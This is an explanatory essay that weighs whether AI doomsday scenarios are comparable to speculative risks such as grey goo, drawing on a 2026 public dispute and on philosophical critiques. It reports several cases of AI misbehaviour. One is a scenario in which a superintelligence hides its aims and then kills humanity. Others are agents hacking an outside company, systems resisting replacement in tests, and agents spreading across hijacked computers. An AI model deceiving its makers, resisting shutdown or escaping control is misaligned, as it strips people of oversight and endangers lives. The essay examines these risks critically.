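# Are AI doomsday scenarios comparable to science-fiction risks from other fields?

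## What does the comparison with science fiction claim, and who makes it?

An AI doomsday scenario is an account of events in which artificial intelligence kills most or all people, or permanently ends human control of the future. A well-known example is "AI 2027", which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any person) hides its aims until its makers trust it. It presides over a boom that ends poverty and cures most diseases. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker believes none of this, which is why he opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the passage.

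Critics like Pinker group AI doomsday scenarios with other imagined technological disasters, such as self-replicating nanomachines that consume all living things or devices that control the minds of whole populations. Defenders of the scenarios answer that AI is different because people can already measure how fast the systems improve and observe how they behave. Both groups include people who build AI for a living.

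### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument is old, but it reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

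Both men added the same caveat, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* quotes alongside their warnings. Hubinger wrote that current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was break into systems and damage infrastructure. They fear machines that nobody has built yet, which is why the fear can be called science fiction.

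Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, called AI doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also thought they help the leading AI companies recruit. NDTV, which carried his remarks in a syndicated report, identifies him as a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained that nobody had asked Hubinger how he arrived at his estimate of 10 per cent, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction would come about, Coxon pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents had hacked an outside company. Ball responded that he could have made up that story himself. Coxon partly conceded the point, writing on X that it is "very difficult to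 convey specific scenarios". But Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports with some dismay in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

In that later essay, dated 7 October, Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of doom, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. The technology critic Paris Marx is harsher. According to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products and draws attention away from duller harms. The accusation of deliberate hype fits Coxon badly, because he left before his Anthropic shares had fully vested and, after some public ridicule, promised to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety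 organisations. Ball himself accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. Motive is weak evidence of whether a warning is true, since a company can profit from a true warning and a sincere employee can be wrong.

Meanwhile, a longer and more careful exchange had begun on 20 September, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, and in his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". He argued, among other things, that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can increase without limit. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation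 of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, and that nobody has a convincing reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human ability.

Pinker wrote about the subject again, at great length, on 23 November. By then he and Alexander had moved closer than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, noted that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation, and that neither wants a ban. They still disagree widely about the odds of extinction. Alexander has estimated them at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

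In November, Coxon said that a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors had been an important factor in his resignation. The slide shows a line rising from July 2024 to October 2026 on a logarithmic scale. It tracks "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for improvements in method that let it train the same model with less computing power. Coxon read the curve as showing that progress keeps accelerating. But the vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT said that the footnote makes the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic engineer dismissed it as standard legal wording, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). Khattab seems closer to being right, at least for outsiders, because they can see the shape of the gain on the slide but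 can't tell its size.

On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. He told the news agency AFP that the problem had become political rather than technical, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

### Overpopulation on Mars

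The most quoted version of the comparison comes from a 2015 interview with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before he joined the Chinese search company Baidu. Asked about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, Ng said that he did not work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The interview, *The case against killer robots*, first ran on the site Fusion and is now on Splinter. Robohub reposted it under the same title on 27 February 2015, within a few days of its first publication.

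Ng used the line again at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, this time about "killer robots". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng added that he didn't object to other people setting up committees on the question, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

Ng asks the listener to suppose that colonists have settled Mars, that the planet is badly polluted and that people there are dying. He then says that working on the problem now is "just not productive". He accepts the disaster for the sake of argument and objects to the timing, since he put it hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. People often retell his remark as a claim that the danger is imaginary.

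### Three claims in one phrase

Somebody who calls AI doom science fiction may be saying any of three things:

- that the evidence for it is as thin as the evidence for, say, runaway nanomachines (the evidence claim);
- that predictions of technological doomsday have a poor record, and this one deserves the same discount (the track-record claim);
- that it should get as little money, attention and law as society gives to other far-fetched dangers (the priority claim).

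Speakers switch between the three claims, sometimes within a sentence. But a person can consistently hold one and reject another, and several people in this dispute do.

Pinker makes the evidence claim. In March 2023 he wrote that talk of an existential threat from AI had become disconnected from every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination", a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces. He described a chain of abstract reasoning that adds one dubious assumption after another. But IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese summary of his September letter, reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and asks for safety engineering with independent oversight. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He ranks extinction low among the risks, but the dangers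 he takes seriously overlap with the early stages of extinction scenarios, so he and Alexander disagree partly about how far those scenarios would progress.

An example relevant to the track-record claim is a 1960 prediction by the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who fitted a curve to world population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers met in Vienna that day to discuss the end of the world. In Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), a report on the conference, the writer concedes that "it is easy to laugh now" but does not conclude that such warnings should be ignored. Governments acted on warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer, which had mounting evidence behind them. The writer judges a warning by whether it shows credible consequences and a way to prevent them, and von Foerster's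 failed prediction does not affect whether the AI warnings meet that test.

Ball draws instead on the forecasters' track record. He distrusts predictions from people in the AI industry, including utopian ones such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball, too, wants urgent legislation on AI, aimed at fraud, deepfakes and similar harms.

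Ng comes closest to making only the priority claim, although he also addressed the evidence when he said that he saw no "realistic path" from the software of 2015 to anything evil. His Mars analogy would apply equally well to a danger that everybody agreed was real, provided it was far enough off, so the analogy weakens as the expected date moves closer. Zack Korman makes a version of the claim that does not depend on dates in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026). He argues that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. His argument assumes that attending to one danger takes attention from the other. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, gave the Vienna meeting some grounds for doubting this. He said that societies rarely collapse from a single cause, and that his long-run worries include AI's power to deepen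 surveillance and inequality.

The distinction matters because an answer to one claim can leave another unanswered. Alexander's comparison of GPT generations is relevant to the claim about evidence, but it would not persuade someone who cares only about the record of past prophecies, and it cannot show by itself that money should go to extinction risks ahead of fraud.

### What the terms cover

A doomsday scenario is a story about how events unfold, while an existential catastrophe is an outcome, either human extinction or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. One can occur without the other. A plague that killed most people but left survivors who rebuilt would be a doomsday scenario but not an existential catastrophe. Conversely, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 of a "false utopia" in which people have irreversibly lost whatever human flourishing depends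 on. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Three further terms describe how AI might cause harm. Misuse means people deliberately use a technology to do harm. For example, a terrorist group might use a chatbot to help make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In Bostrom's standard illustration, a machine built to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories. Loss of control means AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. For example, a swarm of agents might spread across hijacked computers faster than its makers could shut it down.

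Misalignment does not have to end in loss of control. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said OpenAI's staff could have switched off the agents in the July hacking at any time if they had been paying attention.

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from the word "could", which can mean three things. An event is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature. A technology is technically buildable if people know how to make it with means they have or can get by known steps. An event is likely if it will probably happen within a stated period. An overcrowded Mars is physically possible, but nobody can build a Martian city today, and hardly anyone would call overcrowding there likely in this century. Ng put human-level AI in much the same position when he said that it would need "significantly different algorithms". Coxon's "could kill us all" fits any of the three meanings. Hubinger's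 figure is at least a statement about likelihood over a stated period, so other people can ask him what it is based on.

### The four links

To compare AI with nanotechnology or an engineered plague, one needs the same questions for each. Four will do here, and they form a chain from today's world to the feared disaster:

1. The technology exists, or people know how to build it.
2. Somebody has observed its dangerous property.
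3. A worked-out path leads from that property to mass harm.
4. Existing defences would fail.

The more of this chain rests on observation, and the less on assumption, the better the scenario's evidential footing.

An asteroid impact is a good first test case because its science is fairly settled. An asteroid is not a technology, so the first link becomes whether such objects exist. Astronomers have catalogued many thousands of asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth, a few of them several kilometres wide.

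The danger comes from the energy of the collision. In 2013 a rock about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the shock wave injured more than a thousand people.

The geological record holds a precedent for how an impact could cause mass harm. About 66 million years ago, an object roughly ten kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico and threw up enough dust, soot and sulphur to dim the sun. Plants failed, the animals that depended on them starved, and around three quarters of all species died out. The human death toll from such a winter is a fairly safe inference rather than an observation, since no farming civilisation has been observed going through one.

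The fourth link only partly holds. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. People could probably deflect a small asteroid with years of warning. Nobody has tried to move one ten kilometres wide, and an attempt with only a few months' notice would very likely fail.

The asteroid scenario is therefore very well grounded, since most of its links rest on observation. It is also extremely improbable, because impacts of that size happen perhaps once in a hundred million years, or about one chance in a million per century. The four links measure how well grounded a scenario is, not how probable it is.

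A scenario can be dangerous even if one of its steps has never been observed. In early July 1945, nobody had observed a nuclear explosion, yet Hiroshima was bombed about a month later.

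## Why do some philosophers reject arguments built on imagined technologies?

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to people who discuss future technologies confidently without good grounds. The physicists who expected a nuclear explosion in July 1945 were similarly confident, but they had good grounds because they had already run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago and could calculate what a much faster one would do.

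Nordmann was criticising ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some of these ethicists were debating whether everyone would have a right to live for ever. He objected to enthusiasts and opponents alike, because he thought both made an incredible future look credible by arguing over it. He wrote only about a page on AI, but his argument makes the accusation of science fiction precise enough to test.

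### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann calls an argument "if-and-then" when it starts with a technology that may be possible and then treats its consequences as a pressing problem, as though the technology were no longer hypothetical.

His clearest example concerns ageing. He does not dispute that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when somebody shortens this to the accusation that anyone who questions research into immortality is complicit in murder. Whoever makes that accusation is demanding support for the research today without addressing whether it could succeed.

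Nordmann found the same reasoning in claims about molecular manufacturing, the idea of building objects atom by atom with tiny programmable machines. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that if such manufacturing could arrive within 20 to 50 years, society needed to prepare for global abundance and reorganise its economies. This is advice to governments based on a guess about engineering, and a reader who accepts it still doesn't know how likely the machines are or what somebody would have to invent first.

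The slide is easy because "possible" is ambiguous, much like "could" in Jacob Coxon's warning. Nordmann accused nanotechnology's promoters of assuming that people can build whatever the laws of nature allow. He borrowed an example from Alasdair Urquhart, who contrasted devices that people can construct with machines that exist only in mathematics, such as one that passes for human in conversation. Engineers have since built chatbots that do this rather well, so Urquhart's example no longer exists only in mathematics. The distinction is still sound, but people have to recheck from time to time which side a technology is on.

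On AI, Nordmann quoted a 2006 essay in which Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as treating human-level AI as about as likely as not because nobody can rule it out. He compared the argument to creationists' demand for equal standing because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. His criticism seems partly unfair, since people can consider a possibility without giving it even odds. But in that passage Bostrom does ask sceptics to justify their doubt before offering any evidence that such machines are on the way.

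### Two points on a graph

Nordmann called graphs of accelerating progress the most suggestive argument for a future that is supposedly upon us already. These graphs usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth then looks like a straight line, and readers are tempted to extend it into the future.

The model for such graphs is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nordmann accepted that it had roughly held for some decades, partly, he thought, because the chip industry used it as a plan. He objected when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others extended the pattern into a law for all technology.

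His example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress".

This reasoning is weak. The speed had grown twentyfold in four years. If it kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would reach 800 bits a minute in 2010 and 16,000 in 2014. People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is very roughly 750 letters or 6,000 bits, so the devices would have caught up with speech around 2013. If the speed instead rose by the same amount each year, patients in 2020 would have been spelling about 22 letters a minute. Neither curve matches the workshop's date, and two measurements are too few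 to establish which curve, if any, is right.

By 2023 experimental implants were turning patients' attempts to speak into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation, so the forecast was too early but hardly absurd. This progress does not answer Nordmann's second objection. He argued that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, because a thought has meaning and may not be an object that anyone can locate in a brain. The 2023 implants picked up signals for moving the mouth and tongue, which is far from reading thoughts. Similarly, a curve of AI test scores may show how fast the scores are rising, but we need a separate argument to conclude that an AI with high scores could overpower people.

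### Why global warming escapes the objection

In a footnote, Nordmann considered the claim that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. It has the same if-then form as the claims he attacked, but he did not count it among them. He observed that nobody had used it to start a debate on the ethics of underwater life. People used it to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it. Both questions concern the present and the past, for which there is evidence.

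He added that the public and politicians had taken care to convince themselves that the warming was real, or at least highly plausible. The argument for it did not depend on any dramatic scientific breakthrough or entirely new capability.

His Dutch example is a bad forecast. The sea is rising by about four millimetres a year, or ten to fifteen centimetres over three decades. Even someone who starts from a real trend has to check that it leads to the predicted disaster in the predicted time.

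To meet the standard in the footnote, defenders of AI scenarios need a measured trend, a reason to expect it to continue without some unknown invention, and a mechanism that connects what they measure with the harm they fear. Current capability curves are the obvious candidate for the trend. Climate scientists have their mechanism in basic physics, since greenhouse gases trap heat, warm water expands and ice melts. AI researchers have no comparably settled theory of how a system's abilities lead to a catastrophe, and this is where the analogy with warming is weakest.

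Nordmann allowed a second exception, which is that ethicists may question any vision that explicitly underwrites current research, however remote the vision is. In 2007 few people were funding research towards superintelligence, but several of the largest technology companies now name it as a goal and use that goal to raise money. By Nordmann's rule, ethicists may therefore question the goal, although announcing it is no evidence that the companies will reach it.

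### Replies from the defenders of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided scenarios they judged too speculative, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would have to stop. She considered the amount of speculation a distraction. In her view, ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, that sometimes means preparing for an event that will probably never happen, because its effects would be so severe.

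Roache mainly answered Nordmann's complaint that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation wastes it. Nordmann had also complained that if-and-then arguments make remote scenarios look more probable than anyone has reason to think. Roache set that point aside, arguing that it is not by itself a compelling case against speculation. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a person can prepare for an unlikely disaster and still be honest about how unlikely it is. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, credits the exchange with prompting more careful accounts of how ethics depends on knowledge about the future.

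Forecasters can also err by imagining too little. In 1937, a report on technological trends commissioned by President Roosevelt missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers, although the scientific basis for nearly all the developments it missed already existed. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, uses the report to argue that technology forecasting is so bad that nobody should fear an AI apocalypse. But the report failed by leaving out things that were about to happen, so it is as much a reason to distrust confident reassurance as confident alarm.

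In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson gave critics a more precise concept, the mere possibility argument, which draws a conclusion simply from the fact that an action may have some consequence. Its negative form is that A can lead to B and B would be bad, so nobody should do A. Such an argument is sometimes good enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, his friend is right to shout that it may be loaded.

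Some philosophers reject arguments built on imagined technologies because people can construct them without limit, and for opposite conclusions. For example, one could argue that nobody should build advanced AI because it might kill everyone, or that somebody should build it at once because it might stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. As bare possibilities, the two cancel out, so anyone choosing between them has to say why one is more likely. The pistol is different because loaded pistols are common, everybody knows what they do, and checking takes a second.

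Hansson also showed that a possibility that seems impossible to ignore may prove unfounded when examined. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all ordinary water into itself and end life on Earth. Its alleged properties made little sense to chemists, who soon showed that it did not exist.

Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, later described three uses for speculation in bioethics: it can clarify a present problem, prepare for later practical work, or be worthwhile in itself. Their main example of the first is the artificial womb. No existing device can replace pregnancy, but imagining one in today's hospitals makes it easier to see who has real choices about pregnancy now and who is vulnerable to coercion. They asked scholars to make clear why their speculation is valuable and,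 much as Nordmann had, to avoid writing as if the technology were bound to arrive.

Maslen (2015) argued in *Speculating about technology in ethics* that the more a writer has to guess about a technology, the more the writer should stick to theory. She imagined a perfectly safe pill that cures fatigue. Asking whether surgeons should have to take it may teach us something about professional duty, but a medical college can't use the answer to decide what to recommend about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and works better for some people than for others.

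Maslen's rule suits drugs better than disasters, because a medical college can wait for trial results before it issues advice, whereas nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards. There is also some evidence that early work on a doubtful forecast can be useful. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones looked back at the Human Genome Project, which spent five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 Francis Collins imagined that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes, but this did not happen on anything like the scale he described. Even so, the early start helped people draw up guidelines and laws on the use of genetic information in good time. That speculation stayed fairly close to existing science, however, so the example only modestly supports planning for machines that nobody has built.

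Several of Nordmann's points still hold after these replies. He was right that speakers must keep the "if" in their claims and say how likely they think the condition is, and Roache's defence is compatible with that. He was also right to distinguish what nature permits from what people can build, and to demand that anyone who extrapolates a trend explain why it will continue. His claim that talk of enhanced humans is unintelligible does not apply to AI doom. He argued that people can't coherently imagine being something other than they are, but they can understand human extinction without doing so.

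He overreached when he said it did not matter whether anyone could tell better scenarios from worse ones. He thought studying the present closely would be enough. But his own treatment of warming depends on judging one projection more plausible than others, and people who face several alarming projections have to rank them.

### Eighty-one papers on AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's critique to AI. To find out what writers on existential risk take for granted, they searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, read the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110 papers for full reading. At least two of them read each paper, and they dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

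They coded each paper for how it defined AI, how it linked AI to existential risk, how it handled time and probability, and what it said about the material, economic and political conditions such an AI would need.

Many of the papers treated AI as a rival that overtakes people in one contest after another. Many also linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give a false impression of precision and turn their authors into "experts". Almost none of the papers discussed chips, electricity, investment or the companies that own the systems. David Thorstad, one of the few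 exceptions, argued that progress in AI would run into physical limits and falling research productivity.

The reviewers concluded that the futures in these papers were better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers must prioritize. They borrowed the phrase from the historian David Brock, who uses it for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

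This criticism of the academic writing is mostly persuasive. An author who predicts an explosion of machine intelligence without mentioning where the chips will come from has left out something important. However, the reviewers use words such as "many" and "almost no" and don't say how many of the 81 papers had each fault, so a reader can't tell how widespread the weaker arguments are.

We learn less from the review about AI itself. It left out blogs, books and commentaries, which it acknowledges dominate the debate, on the expectation that peer-reviewed journals would contain the most careful arguments. It also excluded the AI companies' own test reports, where much of the evidence about current systems first appears. The search took place about six months before "AI 2027" came out and nearly two years before the July 2026 hacking. A bad argument for a danger also does not show that the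 danger is absent. Some of the papers invoked consciousness without good reason, but the machine in Bostrom's paper-clip story could do its damage without being conscious.

Bareis and colleagues worry that such thinking has already reached lawmakers. They cite SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required safety tests for advanced AI. A legislative analysis of the bill referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which sounds like a clear case of if-and-then reasoning. But developers who test a model for dangerous abilities are finding out whether the "if" is true, which is what Nordmann praised in the response to global warming.

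### Can anyone prove the claim wrong?

The reviewers also write that these AI futures can be neither proven nor disproven. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree sharply about regulation, but both call claims of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. In 2023 Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would refute it.

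The claim that AI will one day kill everyone deserves this complaint because it has no date, so its supporters can always answer "not yet". Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance within a decade does have a date, but a single outcome can hardly refute it. If his figure was below 50 per cent, he thought everyone would probably still be alive in 2036.

A doomsday scenario has many steps, though, and its defenders can turn most of them into conditional predictions that could fail. Here is one possible set, following the four links from technology to disaster:

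- If developers keep increasing the computing power they use for training, the best systems of 2028 will complete longer tasks than those of 2026.
- If testers give a system a goal and then tell it that they plan to replace it, it will sometimes try to stop them.
- If people with no training in biology get help from a chatbot, they will do better at difficult laboratory work than similar people who have only a search engine.
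- If an AI agent copies itself onto outside computers, their owners will fail to remove it within a week.

Each of these is still conditional, and each specifies what would count against it. If testers tried the second on dozens of capable systems and never saw any resistance, a fair-minded person would have to think the whole scenario less likely. Sceptics can also make claims that evidence could count against. Thorstad's argument implies that progress should slow as the limits take effect, and people can watch for that.

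This answers only part of the objection. A forecaster whose prediction fails can move the date or redefine the task, so a prediction is of little use unless the forecaster fixes both in advance. Nobody can test the last step, in which every human defence fails at once, so a scenario could pass every earlier test and still be wrong about the ending. Nobody can test how many people a large asteroid impact would kill either, but the geological record reduces the guesswork, and AI has no such record.

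### What would change Ernest Davis's mind

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, is a sceptic who states his conditions unusually clearly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within the next 200 years at less than one in a hundred. A major problem can fall far short of extinction, so his estimate for extinction was presumably lower still. Hubinger's figure for extinction is at least ten times as high and covers only ten years.

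Davis thought it fairly likely that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm, but he doubted that machines would become a threat on their own. He gave three main reasons for this doubt.

He first denied that great intelligence brings great power. He said that if a genius from 2019 turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could still kill him. His interviewer, Robert Long, raised a critic's reply about a time traveller who gains power over people in the past. In Rob Bensinger's original version, the traveller can bring any modern knowledge and technology he likes. Much of the disagreement is about which story better describes an AI system. A system confined to one computer is more like the genius, while one with access to networks, money and laboratories is more like the equipped traveller.

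Davis also thought it fairly easy to build a machine that people can switch off. He made exceptions for machines that malicious people design to resist being switched off, and for machines that do something too important to interrupt, such as running a power grid. The second exception is large, and it covers more machines as companies and governments hand more of their work to AI.

Finally, Davis expected any machine with human-like intelligence to need common sense, and thought a machine with common sense would see no point in turning the world into paper clips. A defender of the scenarios would answer that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. But Davis also suggested building moral rules into the machines, so he was not relying on understanding alone.

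When Long asked what evidence would change his views, Davis named three developments, including startling progress in machine understanding, which would shorten his timetable for AI and make the safety problem harder. He said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. Chatbots now routinely do this with stories. In 2019 Davis would have been surprised to see AI match people in all areas within 50 years, and by his own test that timetable now needs revision. His arguments about power and off-switches don't depend on the timetable, so they could still hold.

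The next was a discovery that certain kinds of AI system "inherently" turn towards malevolence or purposes of their own. He called this wildly unlikely but not unimaginable. The July hacking by OpenAI's agents is relevant, but one incident can't show that a type of system has an inherent tendency.

Davis's last condition was a social one, that people might start developing dangerous systems uncontrollably. He was already surprised by how much sheer malice there was among hackers. He gave no threshold for this condition, so two people looking at the same AI companies in 2026 could disagree about whether it had been met.

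## How did earlier fears of technological doomsday turn out?

The world has outlived every earlier prediction of its end, but the fears behind those predictions ended for different reasons, and at least one was right about the technology. Some critics cite this record as a reason to doubt AI doom, while Ernest Davis based his doubts on what he thought machines could and couldn't do.

### Grey goo

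In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Engines of Creation*. The book described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, and Drexler calculated how quickly the copies would multiply. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one assembler into more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before then. His calculation shows how fast assemblers could multiply with enough raw materials, but not whether they could use forests or soil as those materials.

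Grey goo is a hypothetical disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, uses the term "global ecophagy" instead. Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days, at least if nobody had prepared. His evidence was that real bacteria copy themselves and that no law of physics forbids a tougher kind. Nobody had built a molecular assembler or knew how to.

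Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience with an essay in Wired (2000). Joy had admired Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists had then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999, one of them told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy went back to the book and decided that the breakthrough for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". It had not happened by around 2020. A molecular switch is far simpler than a machine that builds copies of itself, and Joy did not explain how engineers would get from one to the other.

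Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize in chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about it. Smalley's first objection was that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules that do much of a cell's construction work, manage without them.

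Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the known ones work in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal. A machine that relied on them would have the weaknesses of living things, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that he meant a small factory, where conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at the correct angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that this method could probably build very few things reliably.

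Neither man settled the matter. The New Atlantis (2004) maintained that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, and Smalley had indeed shown that the chemistry was hard without proving it impossible. But it was up to Drexler to show how to build the machine he predicted, and he had designs and calculations rather than a working part. Both also had an interest in the outcome. Smalley feared that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose public support, while Drexler wanted a large research programme aimed at his own goal.

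In 2003, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines about grey goo, as a member of the official working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were already studying nanotechnology for the government. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at a workshop thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might damage people's health in unpredictable ways. The study's final report, published in July 2004, concluded that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

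Saying that a technology is "too far in the future" is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible. Even Alfred Nordmann, a critic of visions such as molecular manufacturing, seems to have thought the question worth settling. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* reports that he supported a call for a scientific academy to say whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility.

Drexler had meanwhile backed away from his own grey goo scenario. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories without self-replicating parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. He now wanted readers to picture a machine like a desktop printer. He did not say that grey goo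 was impossible, and he still feared what people might do deliberately with powerful nanotechnology, so his retreat applies much more to an accident than to a weapon.

Forty years after the book, nobody has built an assembler. The fear has faded because the first of the four links is still missing.

### Recombinant DNA

Twelve years before Drexler's book, molecular biologists had a scare about recombinant DNA, a technology that already worked. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others inserted a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The plasmid kept copying itself there, and the resistance gene still worked.

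Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed some related experiments with SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that those genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is common in laboratories and also lives in the people who work there. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

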